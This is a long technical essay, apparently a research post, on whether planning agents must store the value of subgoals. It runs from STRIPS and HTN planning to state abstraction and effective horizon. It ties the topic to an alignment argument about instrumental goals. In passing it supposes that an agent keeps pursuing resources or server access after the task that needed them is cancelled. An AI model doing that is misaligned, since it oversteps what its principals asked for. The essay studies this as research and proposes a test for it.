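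*Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (He, Brunskill and Roy, 2014) calculates the saving for agents that cannot see the whole state. With |*A*| actions, |*Z*| possible observations and a horizon of *H*, a full search tree has about |*A*|^*H* · |*Z*|^*H* nodes. Macro-actions of length *L* reduce the first factor to the number of macro-actions raised to the power *H*/*L*, but leave the second unchanged. For example, with four actions, three observations and a horizon of 12, using ten macro-actions of four steps each cuts the first factor from about 17 million to 1,000. The second stays at 531,441, so the tree still has about 530 million nodes.

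For problems with suitable structure, He and colleagues found a way to calculate the spread of possible beliefs after a macro-action without listing every sequence of observations. They used it to control a real helicopter that monitored several ground vehicles. An expert supplied the macro-actions, and a poor set would have led to poor plans. The planner carries out only the first action of its chosen macro-action and then plans again, so it can respond to new observations.

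### Goal-Space Planning

An agent can also calculate what its subgoals are worth, and use the results to learn faster. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, start from a given set of subgoals, each a small region of states. The agent learns two things about each subgoal from nearby states: the reward it can expect on the way, *r*, and the chance of getting there, Γ, which is lower for longer trips because of the discount factor γ. It then works in three steps:

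1. Calculate a value for each subgoal *g* by sweeping repeatedly through the subgoals, using *v*(*g*) = max over nearby *g′* of *r*(*g*, *g′*) + Γ(*g*, *g′*) · *v*(*g′*).
2. Pass these values down to ordinary states in the same way, through the best nearby subgoal.
3. While learning, add γ*v*(*s′*) − *v*(*s*) to the reward for each move from a state *s* to a state *s′*.

Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points, γ is 0.9, and there is no other penalty for time. Having the door open is worth 10 × 0.9^2 = 8.1, because two actions remain. Holding the key is worth 8.1 × 0.9^3 = 5.9, and being in the yard is worth 4.8. If the caretaker leaves the door open, the robot has to correct only its local models of reaching an open door. When it recalculates, the yard is worth 7.3 by the direct route and 5.3 by way of the office, so the robot does not fetch the key.

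The third step does not turn the key into a goal, because adding rewards of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. The agent gains the value of a state when it arrives and loses that value when it leaves. If the robot stood still in the office with the key, it would lose 0.59 points at every step. In the three-state example of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, by contrast, the mistaken reward rewarded the agent for staying.

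One test of Goal-Space Planning used a maze of four rooms, with the doorways and the goal as subgoals. After one episode of random movement, a basic learner had updated only the action just before the goal. A learner using Goal-Space Planning had useful feedback on every action it had tried, and it found the shortest path much sooner. In 30 runs of PinBall, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the method also sped up learning and reached an equally good solution.

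When the learner was a neural network, the added rewards were sometimes ten times as large as the real ones, and the agent settled on a worse policy until the researchers scaled or clipped the added rewards. Clipping removes the guarantee of Ng and his co-authors. Errors of up to 20% in parts of the models did not spoil the result, but very inaccurate models misled the agent.

Another experiment tested how the agent adapts when the world changes. A pool of lava appeared on the shorter of two paths through the maze, and the agent had to switch to the longer one. Over 200 runs, it switched fastest when there were subgoals along the longer path. With no subgoal near either path, what the agent learned about the lava did not spread beyond one room. When only the longer path had subgoals, the agent learned to take it before the lava appeared, even though the shorter one was still better.

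Lo and colleagues chose the subgoals themselves and trained the local models in advance, so the experiments show what an agent gains from good subgoals but not how it would find them. Finding them can be hard. Yuu Jinnai and colleagues proved in 2019 that choosing the smallest set of options that brings planning time below a given limit is NP-hard.

For premise 5, it matters that the agent can recalculate the value it stores for each subgoal at any time from its local models. Roice, Panahi and colleagues (2024) argue in *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* that much about the world stays the same, such as that fire hurts and objects fall. A model can store such facts while planning updates the values that follow from them.

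SHARSA, a 2025 agent that made progress on long robot tasks, gets its subgoal values from a trained network and does not plan over subgoals. *Efficient Planning in Large-scale Systems* (2025) instead computes optimal plans for systems described as machines nested inside one another, such as a robot that moves between the locations in a house. A planner can use this nesting by calculating the cost of leaving a room by each door once, then reusing those costs for any goal outside the room.

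### Which subgoals people choose

People seem to choose subgoals that make planning easier. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) models this as choosing a few subgoals to reuse across many trips. For each trip, a planner picks the sequence of subgoals that minimizes the number of steps plus the time a search algorithm needs to find those steps. A good set of subgoals makes this total low on average.

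Whether a subgoal shortens a search depends on the algorithm. On a small grid, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the work of two systematic searches but increased that of a random walk, which might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint.

The researchers compared the predictions of several theories on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places, then tested people on 30 of them. Each participant made 30 longer trips through a network, seeing only the connections from their current place. The places were arranged at random on a circle, so their positions gave no clue about distance. The researchers then asked participants which place they would visit on the way from A to B, which they would set as a subgoal, and where they would want to be able to teleport. Of 952 people who finished, 806 had navigated well enough to be included.

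The table shows how much better each account predicted the answers than random choice did. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Account of how people choose | Place on the way | Subgoal | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places that lie on the most shortest paths | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Places that save the most search (depth-limited search, repeated with rising limits) | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
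| Borders between regions that allow the shortest description of good routes | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Borders between densely connected groups of places | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Places the participant had visited most | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |

Search cost predicted how people divide tasks better than the two rival theories did. The simple rule in the first row did better still, and it makes nearly the same predictions as the search model, so people may use it as a shortcut. The evidence on behaviour is weaker. On trips with several shortest paths, people passed through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance, and the instructions had encouraged them to set subgoals.

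Correa and colleagues point out that finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. Doing so makes sense only if the same subgoals serve many trips. In their model, the agent reuses only the list of useful places. It can remember that a station is a good place to change trains, but it doesn't store a fixed value for being there. The planner recalculates the value of going through each place for every trip because that value depends on the destination.

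### When the worth of a subgoal has to be stored

To choose among subgoals, an agent needs an estimate of what each one leads to. It can often calculate this from the small problem that the subgoals form. In the example with ten candidates for each of three subgoals, the 31 short searches produce a map with 32 states and at most 220 links. Working backwards from the goal takes one look-up per link and gives every candidate's cost-to-go. When the goal changes, the agent can discard these costs and keep the links, which are facts about the world.

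A planner has to keep its heuristic estimates while it plans. Haslum and Helmert (2008) present a theorem that goes back to Marco Valtorta. Suppose A* gets each estimate from a new blind search of a simplified problem. For every state that a blind search of the original problem would have to expand, the program then expands either that state or its simplified counterpart, so the simplification saves nothing. The program can avoid this by computing each simplified value once and storing it, or by simplifying so heavily that one value serves many states, though this makes the estimates less accurate. Recomputing a value each time does bring the cost back, as stated in premise 5, but only within a single search, so it is enough to store the value until the plan is finished.

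Storing subgoal values for longer becomes attractive when planning over the subgoals is itself a large problem. Places are easy, since a map of 10,000 places with ten links each needs only 100,000 look-ups per sweep. Lasting achievements, such as having a key, a permit or a charged battery, are harder because the agent can have any combination of them, and forty achievements have about a trillion combinations. Unless most of them are independent, the agent again has too many states to search, and needs either another level of abstraction or a learned estimate of value.

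An agent may also lack a model of what a subgoal leads to. It can then estimate the subgoal's value only from what happened after it reached similar subgoals, which is the kind of estimate SHARSA learns.

Some subgoals are useful for goals the agent does not have yet. The robot's key opens one door, so the robot can work out the key's value from the day's deliveries. But money or spare battery charge could help with tasks that nobody has assigned, so the agent has no final goal to work backwards from. It could plan for a sample of likely future tasks and average the results, but using a value learned from experience takes much less computation. The case for storing the value of subgoals is therefore strongest for general-purpose resources, which are also the subgoals that most worry alignment researchers.

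## Planning from goals to means without storing subgoal worth

A planner can also find subgoals by reasoning backwards from the goal, which gives a reason for each subgoal. Researchers have built planners of this kind since the 1950s. These planners store several kinds of knowledge, but they don't need a numerical value for each subgoal.

### Means-ends analysis

*Means-ends analysis* compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference and looks for an action that removes it. If that action isn't possible yet, its preconditions become new subgoals, which the planner treats the same way. The General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon (1958) presented in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, used this method.

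Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, adapted the method for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. They expected the robot to have so many possible actions at any moment that trying them all would be impractical. Their program keeps a list of goals. The last entry is the main goal, and every other entry is the precondition of an action that helps achieve the entry after it. For the delivery robot, the list grows like this:

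1. The parcel has to be in the depot. Setting it down there requires the robot to be inside with the parcel.
2. The robot isn't inside. Going in requires it to be at the door with the door open.
3. The door is locked. Unlocking it requires the robot to be at the door with the key.
4. The robot doesn't have the key. Taking it requires the robot to be in the office.
5. The robot isn't in the office. Driving there requires it to be in the yard, which it is.

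The list now has six entries, and STRIPS can start to shorten it. Whenever the first entry is true, the program applies the action it makes possible and removes the entry. It drives to the office, takes the key, adds the two drives that lead to the door, and works through the rest of the list. The plan has seven actions, and for most of the planning only one action was relevant.

STRIPS must still choose which unmet condition to work on first. In step 2 the robot is not at the door and the door is not open. If STRIPS deals with the robot's position first, it produces the nine-action plan that visits the locked door before the office. Nilsson and Fikes intended to rank such alternatives with an evaluation function that considers, for example, how many goals remain. This function estimates the merit of an unfinished plan while the planner is running, but it does not give the key a lasting value.

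### Goal regression

*Goal regression* calculates the least that must be true before an action for a goal to be true after it. Edsger Dijkstra developed the idea for computer programs in 1975, and Richard Waldinger applied it to planning in 1977. If a STRIPS action *a* deletes nothing in the goal *G*, the condition before the action is

(*G* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*),

which means the goal without the facts that *a* adds, together with the preconditions of *a*. Setting the parcel down adds "parcel in the depot" and requires the robot to be inside with the parcel on board. Repeating the calculation gives the whole plan, from the last action to the first:

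| Actions left | Next action | What must be true before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set the parcel down | Inside, parcel on board |
| 2 | Go in | At the door, door open, parcel on board |
| 3 | Unlock the door | At the door, has the key, parcel on board |
| 4 | Drive to the door | In the yard, has the key, parcel on board |
| 5 | Drive back to the yard | In the office, has the key, parcel on board |
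| 6 | Take the key | In the office, parcel on board |
| 7 | Drive to the office | In the yard, parcel on board |

The last condition is true at the start, so the planner has found a plan. It also has to consider other actions at each row. From the second row, driving to the door leads back to the condition "in the yard, door open, parcel on board" with three actions left. If the caretaker has left the door open, this condition is already true in the yard, so the planner stops there and never considers the key.

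Each condition lists only the facts that matter, so it covers every situation in which they are true, whatever is happening at the robot's other sites. Each condition also has a cost-to-go. A robot could save these rows and look them up later, and they would still be correct when the door is open, because the condition includes the reason for fetching the key.

The calculation is short because STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the facts on its lists. Without this assumption, a planner needs a rule for how each fact changes. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, use four cases just to define when a block has nothing on top of it after an action.

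### Cancelling the delivery halfway

Suppose the customer cancels after three actions, when the robot is back in the yard with the key. The robot's list still contains being at the door with the key, being at the open door, being inside with the parcel, and having the parcel in the depot. Each entry is there only because of the next one, so once the cancellation removes the last entry, the program can delete the rest. If the caretaker then asks for the key, the robot has no reason to keep it.

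If a robot chose its actions using a stored worth of 3 points for having the key, it would count handing the key over as a loss of 3 points, even after the cancellation.

The list protects the robot only if the program uses the links between entries. A program that copies the remaining actions into a separate schedule and runs them without checking the reasons for them will send the robot to the depot even after the cancellation. Checking the reasons takes little computation here, since the robot only compares a few conditions with the current situation after each action. Yudkowsky's argument that a competent agent would keep checking its subgoals against the final goal is plausible for such a planner.

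### When subgoals interfere

Working on one subgoal at a time can fail when achieving one undoes another. The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, which Gerald Sussman described in his work on planning at MIT in the 1970s. Block C is on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

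If the planner puts A on B first, it moves C to the table and A onto B. It then has to take A off, put B on C and put A back, for a total of five moves. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of the pile. The planner takes the pile apart and puts A on B, but B is no longer on C, so it needs seven moves in all. The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. To find it, the planner has to interrupt its work on one subgoal to deal with the other.

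Regression finds the short plan because it handles both subgoals together. The last move must be A onto B, because B couldn't be moved onto C with A already on top of it. Before that move, B must be on C with nothing on A or B. Regressing this condition through the move of B onto C gives the requirement that nothing is on any of the three blocks, and moving C to the table achieves that.

Storing the worth of subgoals would make planning worse in this example. If each finished subgoal earned a point, moving B onto C would appear to be the best first move because it earns a point immediately, but even the best plan that starts this way is two moves longer than necessary. Regression, however, requires the planner to search for both subgoals together, so it loses the reduction in search that comes from splitting them.

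### Planning with written recipes

*Hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning starts with a task to carry out instead of a state to reach. A person writes recipes, called *methods*, that break tasks into smaller ones, and the planner applies them until only basic actions remain. SHOP2, which Dana Nau and colleagues published in 2003, plans the steps in the order in which the robot will carry them out, so it always knows the situation in which each task begins. The delivery robot needs four recipes:

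- **Deliver the parcel:** get into the depot, then set the parcel down.
- **Get into the depot, if the door is open:** drive to the door and go in.
- **Get into the depot, if the door is locked:** fetch the key, drive to the door, unlock it and go in.
- **Fetch the key:** drive to the office, take the key and drive back to the yard.

On a normal day, the planner gets its seven actions by breaking down three tasks, without any search. If the door is open, it uses the other recipe, which leaves out the key.

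Recipes can describe tasks that a goal state cannot. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, give the example of a round trip to New York, whose final state is the same as its initial state. Recipes can also exclude unwanted plans. If the recipe for driving to New York applies only to people who already have a licence, the planner will not add learning to drive to the plan.

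When the customer cancels, the planner can drop every task that belongs to "deliver the parcel" only if it has recorded how it broke that task down. In Erol and colleagues' formal definition, the steps of a recipe replace the original task, so a planner that keeps only the current steps has no record of what they are for.

The recipes are themselves stored knowledge about which subgoals serve which tasks. The robot's recipes record that a locked door calls for the key, but not how many points the key is worth. Someone has to write the recipes, and Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues warn in *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* that this is a substantial burden and can make the planner brittle. If the office is shut and there is a spare key in the gatehouse, a robot with only these four recipes will fail even if it could drive to the gatehouse and take the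 key, whereas STRIPS would find that plan.

An agent can also learn such links, as *Beyond the Rational Player* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2013) shows with a program for Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop a civilization. The program watches an instructor play and infers which quantities influence which others. For example, producing more food on the land around a city increases the city's food supply, so producing more food there becomes a subgoal of increasing the supply. Working out the links again for every decision was too slow, so the program stores them. Looking one up is 36 to 250 times as fast as computing it.

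Recomputing the subgoals took too long, which is direct evidence of the pressure behind premise 5. But the program stores the links between goals, not what each subgoal is worth. To choose an action, it searches down from the top goal and takes an action that serves the highest goal it can. If several actions serve the same goal, a rule written by the designers selects the one that leaves the most future options open.

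### What the recipes save

Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether the recipes lead to a valid plan, even if the world has a finite number of states. A planner that only has to reach a state never needs to visit the same state twice, so in a finite world it has a limited number of plans to check. But an HTN task can require the robot to pass through the same state many times, and there may be no limit on the length of the plan.

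The proof uses recipes like grammar rules, which expand one symbol into others. Erol and colleagues translate two grammars into two sets of recipes and make the actions from the two sets alternate. A valid plan then exists only if both grammars can produce the same string, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars of the type they use.

The construction needs recipes that lead back to themselves and tasks whose steps can interleave. Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, determined how hard the problem is under various restrictions. The table gives their results for recipes without variables. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory.

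| Recipes | Steps in a fixed order | Steps can interleave |
|---|---|---|
| No recipe leads back to itself | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| A recipe can repeat only through its last step | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| No restriction | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

Interleaving is difficult but useful. If the robot has parcels for two depots and both keys hang in the office, a planner that finishes one delivery before starting the next will send the robot to the office twice, while one that can interleave the steps need only send it once.

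Even the easiest cases in the table are as hard as STRIPS planning. One reason is that a few recipes can describe a very long plan. If each of thirty recipes carries out the previous one twice, the last one produces more than a billion actions. Recipes reduce search to the extent that their author has made the choices in advance. The delivery is easy because only one recipe applies in each situation, so the author has already made all the choices.

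### Angelic bounds

A planner can save a lot of work if it can judge a rough plan before filling in the details. Nilsson and Fikes considered letting STRIPS use "fictitious" actions, which the program would assume were possible and work out later. The risk is that the plan turns out to be impossible to complete. In 2007 Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe showed how to reduce this risk by giving each abstract step two descriptions. The optimistic description covers every state the step might reach, with a lower limit on its cost. The pessimistic description covers only states that the step can certainly reach, with an upper limit on its cost.

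The approach is called *angelic* because the planner chooses how to carry out each step and so picks the outcome that suits it best. If the pessimistic description of a rough plan reaches the goal, the plan works, and the planner can leave the details until later. If even the optimistic description misses the goal, the planner can discard the plan. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* uses the example of earning a PhD to explain why this matters for long horizons. A PhD may take millions of actions at the level of reading a word or pressing a key, so nobody can plan one without abstract steps.

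Suppose the delivery robot can either fetch the key, which would take 7 to 9 minutes in total, or ask a caretaker to open a side entrance, which would take 13 to 30 minutes in total. The planner can discard the side entrance at once, because its best case is slower than the worst case with the key. It doesn't need to work out how to find the caretaker.

These limits are stored numbers about abstract steps, but they describe what a step costs, whereas subgoal worth describes what it leads to. Vega-Brown and Roy (2018) say in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* that angelic planners use their abstractions in much the same way as A* uses a heuristic. However, the limit on "fetch the key" stays the same whether the robot needs the key for a delivery or for an inspection. If the customer cancels, the robot still has a stored limit showing that fetching the key takes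 at least three minutes, but this gives it no reason to fetch the key.

The distinction disappears for the most abstract step, which stands for everything that remains to be done. A lower limit on its cost is a cost-to-go for a particular goal, like an entry in a pattern database, but the planner doesn't always have to store it. Vega-Brown and Roy calculate many of their limits from distances and the layout of the space when the planner needs them. With such limits, they found near-optimal routes through door-and-switch puzzles with about 10^13 states.

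Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, in *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, tested several planners on a simulated robot that moves objects between four tables. The best plans had 72 actions for three objects and 101 for four. The table gives the median time over five problems of each size.

| Planner | Method | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | Heuristic search without recipes | 382 s | No result |
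| SAHTN | Recipes, with each subproblem solved separately | 657 s | No result |
| AHA* | Recipes and angelic bounds | 51 s | 258 s |
| DASH-A* | All three techniques | 8 s | 22 s |

DASH-A* solves each subproblem at most once and stores its cost and solution for reuse, but the planner can delete these when the plan is ready. How much the bounds help depends on their accuracy. In a version with a realistic robot arm, where the bounds were weak, SAHTN took 18 seconds for three objects, DASH-A* took 29 and AHA* took 235.

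### A network that proposes subgoals

A neural network can learn to propose subgoals without written recipes. *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity* (Cheng and Brown, 2024) presents such a network, the *goal-reducer*, which takes the current state and the goal and outputs a state between them. The agent feeds this subgoal back in as the new goal and repeats the process until the subgoal is one step away. A second network then chooses the action. The agent can tell when to stop because this second network gives a clear output only for neighbouring states.

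The training data come from an agent that wanders at random. Cheng and Brown remove the loops from its path and train the goal-reducer on states that lie between two points on the remaining path. If the robot drives from the yard to the office, back to the yard and on to the depot door, the trip to the office is a loop and is removed. If the robot took the key on that trip, the trip stays, because being in the yard with the key is a different state from being there without it.

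The method uses no rewards or learned values. In a maze of 19 × 19 squares, it learned to reach goals faster than a standard learner that stores the value of each action, with or without help from the goal-reducer. Cheng and Brown also compared the network with brain scans of people who had to find a key before opening a chest. The network's activity resembled activity in brain areas linked to goals and habits, but this is weak evidence that the brain uses the same method.

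The network still works when the goal changes because the goal is one of its inputs. It can go out of date if the world changes, such as when someone walls up a doorway. Random wandering is also a poor way to learn about long tasks. A robot choosing at random among four actions completes the seven-step delivery by the shortest route only once in 16,384 attempts on average, though it sometimes succeeds by a longer route.

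### Task breakdowns written by language models

Language models can write task breakdowns in ordinary words, which removes much of the work of writing recipes by hand. ChatHTN, which Héctor Muñoz-Avila and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an HTN planner that queries ChatGPT for a breakdown when none of its recipes apply. The planner still checks the result against its description of the actions, so any plan it returns is valid.

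Other agents rely entirely on the model to break a goal into subgoals. In ReAcTree (Choi et al., 2025), an agent can split its goal and pass each subgoal to a new agent, forming a tree. On one set of simulated household tasks, ReAcTree reached the goal 61% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent that used the same model but worked through the task in a single sequence.

Revising the plan during a task also helps. Lutfi Eren Erdogan and colleagues trained one model to write plans for tasks on websites and another to carry them out. Rewriting the plan after every step raised the success rate on the WebArena-Lite benchmark from about 44% to 54%. Their full system, Plan-and-Act (2025), reached about 58%.

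Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further in 2025, when their system solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each call to the model produced one move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led the vote by a set margin. Without voting, an error rate of one in a thousand moves would have left almost no chance of finishing. But the prompt contained the rule for solving the puzzle, so the experiment tested whether models can follow a known breakdown of a problem over a very long horizon, not whether they can find one.

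Coding agents commonly keep a written to-do list during long tasks, but METR's time horizons don't separate the effect of the list from that of the model's training. The list is easy to inspect, but the model's next action also depends on its trained weights, which could store something like subgoal worth. A to-do list may also lack the links that STRIPS keeps between a subgoal and its reason, so an item such as "get access to the server" can stay on the list after the task that needed it is gone. Researchers could test for both problems by cancelling a task halfway, as in the delivery example, and recording which subgoals the agent still pursues.

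## Whether abstraction and better world models can replace stored value

The count *b^d* includes every possible sequence of actions separately. Most differences between sequences do not matter, and an agent that knows which ones do faces a far smaller problem. The strongest reply to premise 5 is that, because of this, an agent with a good enough understanding of its world could plan over the few things that affect the outcome, without storing what anything is worth.

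If the delivery robot also tracks twenty yes-or-no facts that don't affect deliveries, such as whether the office lights are on, its 32 states become about 34 million. A planner that ignores those facts needs only the original 32. The 400-state office robot of Boutilier and colleagues tracks its location, the user's mail and coffee, and the tidiness of a laboratory. For a user who wants only coffee, the robot needs to track its location, whether there is a request and whether it is carrying coffee, which makes 20 states. For a user who also wants the mail and a tidy laboratory, it needs all 400. Abstraction therefore helps less when one agent serves many goals.

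### Which states an agent can treat as one

*State abstraction* groups detailed states and plans over the groups. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman set out five rules for forming the groups. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarizes the results for each rule. In the table, planning means dynamic programming over the groups, and learning means estimating each action's value by trial and error.

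| Rule | Two states share a group if they have | Planning finds a best policy | Learning finds a best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | the same reward and the same chance of moving to each group, for every action | Always | Always |
| Same values under any policy | the same value for every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Always | Always |
| Same optimal values | the same value for every action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards | Always | Always |
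| Same best action and value | the same best action, worth the same amount | Always | Always, though the values may never settle |
| Same best action | the same best action | Not always | Not always |

Each rule allows larger groups than the one above it, and grouping by best action alone makes the groups too large. Suppose one road leads to a depot, where a delivery earns 10 points, and another leads to a shed, where it earns 1. The robot cannot turn back on either road, and it loses 2 more points on the road to the depot. The best action at either door is to go in, so this rule puts both doors in one group. The two roads then seem to lead to the same place, and the planner takes the road to the shed because it loses fewer points. If the rule also compares values, it keeps the doors apart, because going in is worth 10 points at one and 1 at the other.

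An agent needs only a world model to apply the same-model rule. The bottom three rules in the table often shrink the problem more, but they refer to optimal values or best actions, so the agent generally has to solve the problem before it can form the groups.

Walsh and colleagues get around this circularity by solving several sample problems in full, finding which features matter in them, and ignoring the other features in new problems. In their example, an agent moves through a small grid, and each state also has a colour and a counter, each with *d* possible values. Changing the colour is never the best action, but its penalty is larger for some colours than for others. Grouping states by the optimal values of all actions can drop the counter but has to keep the colour, because the colour affects the value of changing it. Grouping them by the best action and its value can drop both. With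 *d* = 100, the first rule makes the problem 100 times smaller and the second makes it 10,000 times smaller.

The agent needs values to find out which features matter, but it can then discard the values and keep only the list of features. It then stores knowledge of what is relevant rather than what is valuable, which helps the reply to premise 5. The list is reliable only if the sample problems were many and typical, since a rare problem may depend on a feature that none of the samples needed.

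Exact matches are uncommon, so a practical agent groups states that are merely similar. The possible loss has a known limit. Suppose the optimal value of each action varies by at most ε within a group, and γ is the discount factor. The values that the agent calculates over the groups are then wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). Acting on values with an error of δ can lose up to 2δ/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most

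2ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the limit is 20,000ε. If the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, and so at most 100 in total, ε has to be below 0.00005 to guarantee a loss of less than 1 point. A horizon ten times as long makes the limit a hundred times larger. Real losses can be far smaller, but in the worst case rough grouping, like storing values, gets riskier as the horizon grows.

### Estimates worked out on the spot

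A planner can also use estimates of cost-to-go without storing them. The best-known example is FF (Fast-Forward), a planner that Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001. It uses *delete relaxation*, which ignores the list of facts that each STRIPS action makes false. In this simplified world, the robot is still in the yard after it has driven to the office. FF calculates its estimate for a state in three steps:

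1. Start with the facts that are true now. Add every fact that some possible action would make true, and repeat until the goal appears.
2. Work backwards from the goal, choosing one action for each fact that the plan needs and that is not yet true.
3. Count the chosen actions.

From the yard, the robot would drive to the office, take the key, drive to the door, unlock it, go in and set the parcel down. The estimate is 6, one less than the true cost, because it leaves out the drive back to the yard. If the caretaker has left the door open, the estimate is 3 and doesn't involve the key, so FF avoids the mistake that storing a value for the key would cause.

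The calculation is fast because facts only accumulate, so step 1 ends after at most as many rounds as there are facts. Recomputing estimates by blind search would save nothing, according to Valtorta's theorem, but FF does not use blind search to calculate them. FF also does not look for the shortest simplified plan, which is NP-hard to find, so its estimates can also be too high.

The estimates can also fail to show which action to take. The estimate is 6 in the yard, in the office without the key, and at the locked door. FF searches outwards from such flat stretches until it finds a state with a lower estimate, which here is the office with the key, at 5. After that, the estimate falls by one with every correct action. Flat stretches can be much longer in other problems, and the search across them can grow exponentially.

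Even nearly perfect estimates leave a lot of search when the plan must be the shortest possible. Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger showed in 2008 that in several standard test domains, A* has to examine exponentially many states even if its estimate is never wrong by more than a small constant. Suppose the robot can deliver forty parcels in any order at the same total cost. Each of the roughly one trillion combinations of delivered parcels then lies on some shortest plan. If the estimate is one step too low everywhere, A* has to examine all of them to rule out a shorter plan. A planner that accepts any working plan can stop much sooner.

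### The case for general-purpose search

Delete relaxation works for any goal in any domain with a STRIPS description. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) makes a broader argument of this kind in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics seem to be specialized. Yet people can plan an unfamiliar job reasonably well, so they cannot be learning a new set of heuristics for every goal.

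One explanation is that people can generate heuristics when they need them, by dropping most of the constraints on a problem, solving what is left, and using the answer as a guide. In Wentworth's example, someone with a full calendar and a dozen grocery stores nearby plans a shopping trip by first looking for a free hour and ignoring everything else. Then they add the other constraints back, such as getting frozen food home quickly, and choose an hour at the end of the day.

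The other explanation is that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a useful guide between almost any two cities. Someone who is always short of time can start by checking the calendar, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. Wentworth adds that a search procedure that accepts any goal can also call itself on its own subproblems, so one compact procedure can handle many problems. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he expects training to favour compact procedures and so to produce this kind of search.

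Wentworth concedes a point that matters for premise 5: some subproblems recur across many goals, and storing their solutions speeds up search for all of them. Such a solution is a method, such as how to earn money, rather than a number for how good money is. But he also thinks that the same few scarce things, such as time and money, limit most plans. If so, storing a price for each of them would also help with most plans, and a stored price is close to a subgoal's worth.

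The argument rests on examples, without experiments. Ivan Vendrov, who commented on the post, was persuaded that general ways of generating heuristics make learned search more likely, but he rejected the step about compactness because he thought training favours networks with small weights rather than short descriptions. Leon Lang asked how an agent solves the simplified problem, if not by trying options. Wentworth replied that trying options is fine once the subproblem is small, and that most of the work is in making it small. An agent also has to know which constraints to drop. When the robot's planner ignored the lock, it produced a plan of nine actions instead of seven. Knowing that locks matter is stored knowledge about the yard, though not a stored value.

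### How far ahead an agent really has to look

The exponent in *b^d* may also be much smaller than the horizon. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how many steps an agent has to search if it plays at random afterwards. Their algorithm, GORP, tries every sequence of *k* actions from the current state. It follows each sequence with *m* random playouts to the end of the task, averages the total rewards, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With *A* actions and a horizon of *T*, this takes

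*T*²*A^k m* = *T*²*A*^(*k* + log_*A* *m*)

steps of experience. The *effective horizon*, *H*, is the smallest value of *k* + log_*A* *m* at which GORP has at least an even chance of finding a best policy. With four actions, searching two steps ahead and playing 64 random games from each end point gives 2 + 3 = 5. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), which depends only on the discount factor, goes by the same name but is a different measure.

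Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 environments without randomness, from Atari games, the Procgen games and small grid worlds. They also ran two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found a best policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action with the highest average reward when followed by random play. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon predicted with 86% accuracy which environments each algorithm would solve. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN.

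In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula puts the experience needed at about 10^25 steps, and the formula based on the effective horizon puts it at 184 million at most. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

With random playouts, the agent estimates values afresh, as Go programs did in 2006, so these results favour the reply to premise 5. The results also weaken premise 1, since an agent can handle a long task with a short search if random play is enough to tell good positions from bad ones. This holds even when the reward is delayed, so that each correct action earns a point but the agent receives the points only at the end, because the playouts still count them.

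The advantage disappears when only one sequence of actions earns any reward. If the delivery robot has exactly seven actions to deliver the parcel and gets no credit for partial progress, random play almost never succeeds, and the effective horizon is about as long as the full one. Rewards for intermediate states can make such a problem easy, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon predicted how much these rewards helped in 77 modified grid worlds. But choosing the rewards well takes some knowledge of what the intermediate states are worth, so there is again a reason to store value in tasks of this kind.

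The test environments also had horizons of only 10 to 200 steps, and some were shortened to keep the number of states manageable. For full-length games, the researchers could only compare the algorithms directly. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven Atari games and at least one of them in three more. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the analysis to environments with chance events and notes that learning rarely works when the effective horizon is long.

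### A perfect model still leaves the search

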